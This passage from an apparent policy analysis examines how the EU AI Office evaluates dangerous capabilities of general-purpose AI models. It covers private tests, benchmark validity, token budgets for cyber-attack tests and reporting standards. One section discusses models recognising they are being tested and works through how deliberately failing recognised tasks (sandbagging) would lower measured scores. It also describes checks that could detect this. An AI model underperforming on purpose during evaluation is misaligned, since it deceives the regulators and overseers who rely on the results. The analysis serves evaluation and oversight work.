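Outside evaluators won't be able to run the new tests even when they are finished, because the tender makes them "private to the Commission". There is a good reason to keep them private, since the questions and answers in public tests tend to end up in training data, and companies can also tune their models to do well on them. But independent researchers can't check whether a private test is any good. If the Commission ever fines a company based on a private test, the company's outside experts will probably see it, so the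 AI Office would be wise to hold some tasks in reserve.

FAR.AI's contract provides a modest €1.8 million over three years for three consortium members and three subcontractors, or about €100,000 a year for each organisation. That might pay for one specialist at each. A single uplift study, with volunteers, laboratory time and a control group, could use up a large part of the money.

The cyber contract became public three months after the AI Office got its enforcement powers. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the consortium aims to standardise adversarial testing and evaluations of offensive cyber capability. The article's subheading suggests that the programme could lead to compulsory technical audits before companies deploy highly capable models. Legislators would have to change the Act first, because it doesn't require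 an outside audit of any general-purpose model before release.

### What an evaluator can use now

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has published useful criticism of existing tests. Eriksson, Purificato, Noroozian and colleagues, most of whom worked there, reviewed about 100 studies of the shortcomings of AI benchmarks for *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). The problems included poorly documented data, test questions that leaked into training data, and commercial pressure to produce record scores. An evaluator can use the paper as a checklist of ways her own test might fail, but it doesn't offer a better test.

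The Commission has also sought new methods through its research budget. Ideal-ist's *HORIZON-CL4-2025-04-DIGITAL-EMERGING-04* reproduces a call, now closed, for projects to develop new ways of evaluating what general-purpose models can do and what risks they pose. The results are meant to help the AI Office enforce the Act and help developers evaluate their own models. This suggests that the Commission doesn't think existing methods are good enough for either purpose.

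The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are further along, but their work is more general. Their 2025 specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 explains how to apply ordinary software-testing standards to AI systems. They have also started projects on red teaming and on systems that generate text from prompts. A tester can already use the published specification to plan her tests, name them consistently and decide what to record. It contains no hacking tasks and no method for deciding whether a model's help with a virus is dangerous. A European committee could later adopt some of this work.

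Government AI institutes have come closest to running the same test in several places. Their international network holds joint testing exercises, in which the AI Office takes part. In the third exercise, in July 2025, the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests of AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The members mainly aimed to study how to test agents, not to rank models. An exercise like this shows which choices change the result when different teams run the same tasks, which a standards committee will need to know, but it doesn't bind anyone to a procedure.

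The UK's institute also offers its testing software, Inspect, for free, with a library of more than 100 ready-made tests. A small firm can download it and start the same day. Inspect runs the model, gives it tools and records every step, so a second team can repeat the work without rebuilding the setup. The evaluator still has to judge whether the chosen tasks are informative about the risk.

Developers share some practices through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its AI Safety Fund, which started with money from those companies and from philanthropists, pays outsiders to develop tests. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a benchmark and human uplift study by Nemesys Insights, and SecureBio's tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. FAR.AI also received a grant,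 and all three organizations work on the AI Office's contract for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk.

A research grant from a pooled fund is a much weaker tie than a fee from the company under investigation, and experts with no ties would be hard to find in such a small field. Still, these organisations are helping to decide what the regulator counts as dangerous. The AI Office should publish how it dealt with these ties when it awarded the contracts.

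Biology may get a common evaluation method before the other risks do. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI have set up a working group on how to carry out biological evaluations. Its experts come from China, the EU, the UK and the US, and SecureBio provides technical input. SecureBio (2026) says it had already won a contract for such evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the same few specialists write the tests for the US government and the EU and also advise the working group, results should become easier to compare, but the tests would also share any weaknesses.

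### Does a benchmark measure what its name suggests?

An evaluator can't assume that somebody has checked an existing test. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. They found weaknesses in how researchers defined abilities, chose tasks and scored answers. Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods when comparing models, so many reported differences could be due to chance.

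The review covered academic benchmarks. The private tests that companies use for dangerous capabilities may be better or worse, and outsiders usually can't find out which.

The same weaknesses could appear in the company's hacking test. Suppose the evaluator reads all 88 failed attempts and finds that in ten of them the model broke into the target but submitted its answer in the wrong format. The test would then be partly measuring whether the model follows formatting rules. If she counts those ten as successes, the score rises from 12% to 22%, above the company's 15% tier.

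Citing a well-known benchmark is therefore a poor answer if the AI Office challenges the result. She needs a definition of the ability, written before the test, and an argument that the tasks represent it. A count of failures by cause also helps. Reading 88 transcripts takes a few days, which is much less work than defending a score after someone else reads them and finds it unsound.

### Models that know they are being tested

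Companies use tests to predict how a model will behave in real use, but the prediction is less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which came from tests and which from real use.

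The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means roughly that, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, it would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models recognised tests of agents more easily than tests in a chat window, which is awkward for the hacking test because it involves agents.

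The study doesn't show that models use this ability to cheat. The researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can answer the question when asked may never raise it on its own. But a little arithmetic shows how much damage it could do. If a model recognises a share *r* of the tasks as tests and deliberately fails all of those, its measured success rate is:

measured rate = (1 − r) × true rate

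A model that could solve 30% of the tasks, but recognised 60% of them as tests and failed those, would score 0.4 × 30% = 12%, the same as the company's result. This assumes that it recognises hard and easy tasks equally often. A bigger sample wouldn't correct the score, just as it wouldn't correct for weak elicitation.

The evaluator has to produce evidence, separate from the score, that the model performed as well as it could. She could rewrite some of the tasks to look like ordinary customer work and see whether the score changes. She could also fine-tune the model on similar tasks, since a large jump in score after a little training suggests that the ability was already there. Many teams search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Such remarks are informative, but their absence is only weak reassurance, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

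None of these checks is conclusive. If the company tells the AI Office that it ruled out deliberate underperformance, it is claiming more than anyone can currently show. It would do better to report which checks it ran and how large an effect each would probably have caught.

### The same model with a bigger budget

How much a model achieves also depends on how long the tester lets it work. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute measured this by giving seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, different token limits for attacking two simulated networks. The attack took 32 steps on the company network and 7 on the industrial control system.

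Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no plateau. The person running the model needed no extra skill for this. Newer models also did better with the same number of tokens. At 10 million tokens, the average on the company network rose from 1.7 steps for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest.

An evaluator who reports that a model can't do a task has only found that the model didn't do it within the budget tested. The evaluator has to justify that budget by what the attacker in the scenario could spend. At a hypothetical price of €5 per million tokens, 100 million tokens cost €500, which even a small criminal group could afford. A company that stopped at 10 million tokens to save money would struggle to explain why attackers would do the same.

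An evaluator should run the test at several token budgets and report all the results. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the safety margin should allow for further gains. It is much better for the company to measure how the score changes with the budget than for the AI Office to rerun the test with ten times the tokens and get a different result.

### Standardise now, or wait?

People who want to wait before setting a standard fear writing weak methods into law, and the field moves fast enough to give them a good case. *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (Euronews, 2 December 2026) reported that a test meant to be very hard had become a poor way to tell strong models apart. Bertuzzi also noted that technical advances and changes to the rules could make standards for models irrelevant. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already found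 that precise standards for AI are difficult to write, and treated general-purpose systems as a separate problem.

A bad standard would protect the companies that followed it, because of the presumption of conformity. Suppose a committee had fixed the budget for hacking tests at 10 million tokens in 2025. A company could have followed the standard, underestimated its model's hacking ability and left the AI Office to prove that something was wrong. Under the Code, the AI Office can tell the company that its method is no longer good enough.

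The argument against waiting is that it lets companies choose their own tests. Each provider picks its own tasks, number of attempts, budget and threshold, and these choices can affect the results more than real differences between models do. In the earlier example, the same model solved 12% of the tasks with one attempt and could reach 72% with ten. Two companies could report those figures for equally dangerous models, and a reader who saw only the headline numbers would wrongly conclude that one was more dangerous. The AI Office has too few people to redo the tests, so it depends on reports that it can compare.

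The lack of a standard may also be unfair to companies. A provider that has tested its model carefully still can't know whether the AI Office will accept its method, and may not know for years.

Both sides have a point, but they mostly have different kinds of standard in mind. A list of tasks with pass marks would go out of date, and nobody should put one into a European standard now. A reporting standard, however, could require every provider to state the number of attempts, the token budget, the tools, the uncertainty in the score, the causes of failure and the checks for deliberate underperformance. New models in the past two years wouldn't have made any of those items obsolete, and reporting them would have made the 12% and the 72% comparable.

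A company could document a weak test well and claim the presumption of conformity for it. The Commission could prevent this when it cites the standard by limiting the presumption to how a company documents its evaluations. Whether the evaluations were good enough would still be open to challenge. EN 18286 already works much like this.

Standard-setting may also get faster. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms meant to cut the average time from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). Under the proposal, companies could make wider use of technical specifications from outside the official standards bodies, and unfinished drafts could help to show conformity. That would suit model evaluations, because the useful documents are coming from institutes and small specialist groups. But Parliament and the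 member states have yet to agree to the proposal, and four years is still a long time in this field.

The AI Office could act sooner by publishing the template its contractors are already writing for reporting risk assessments. It could do this without revealing any of the private tests.
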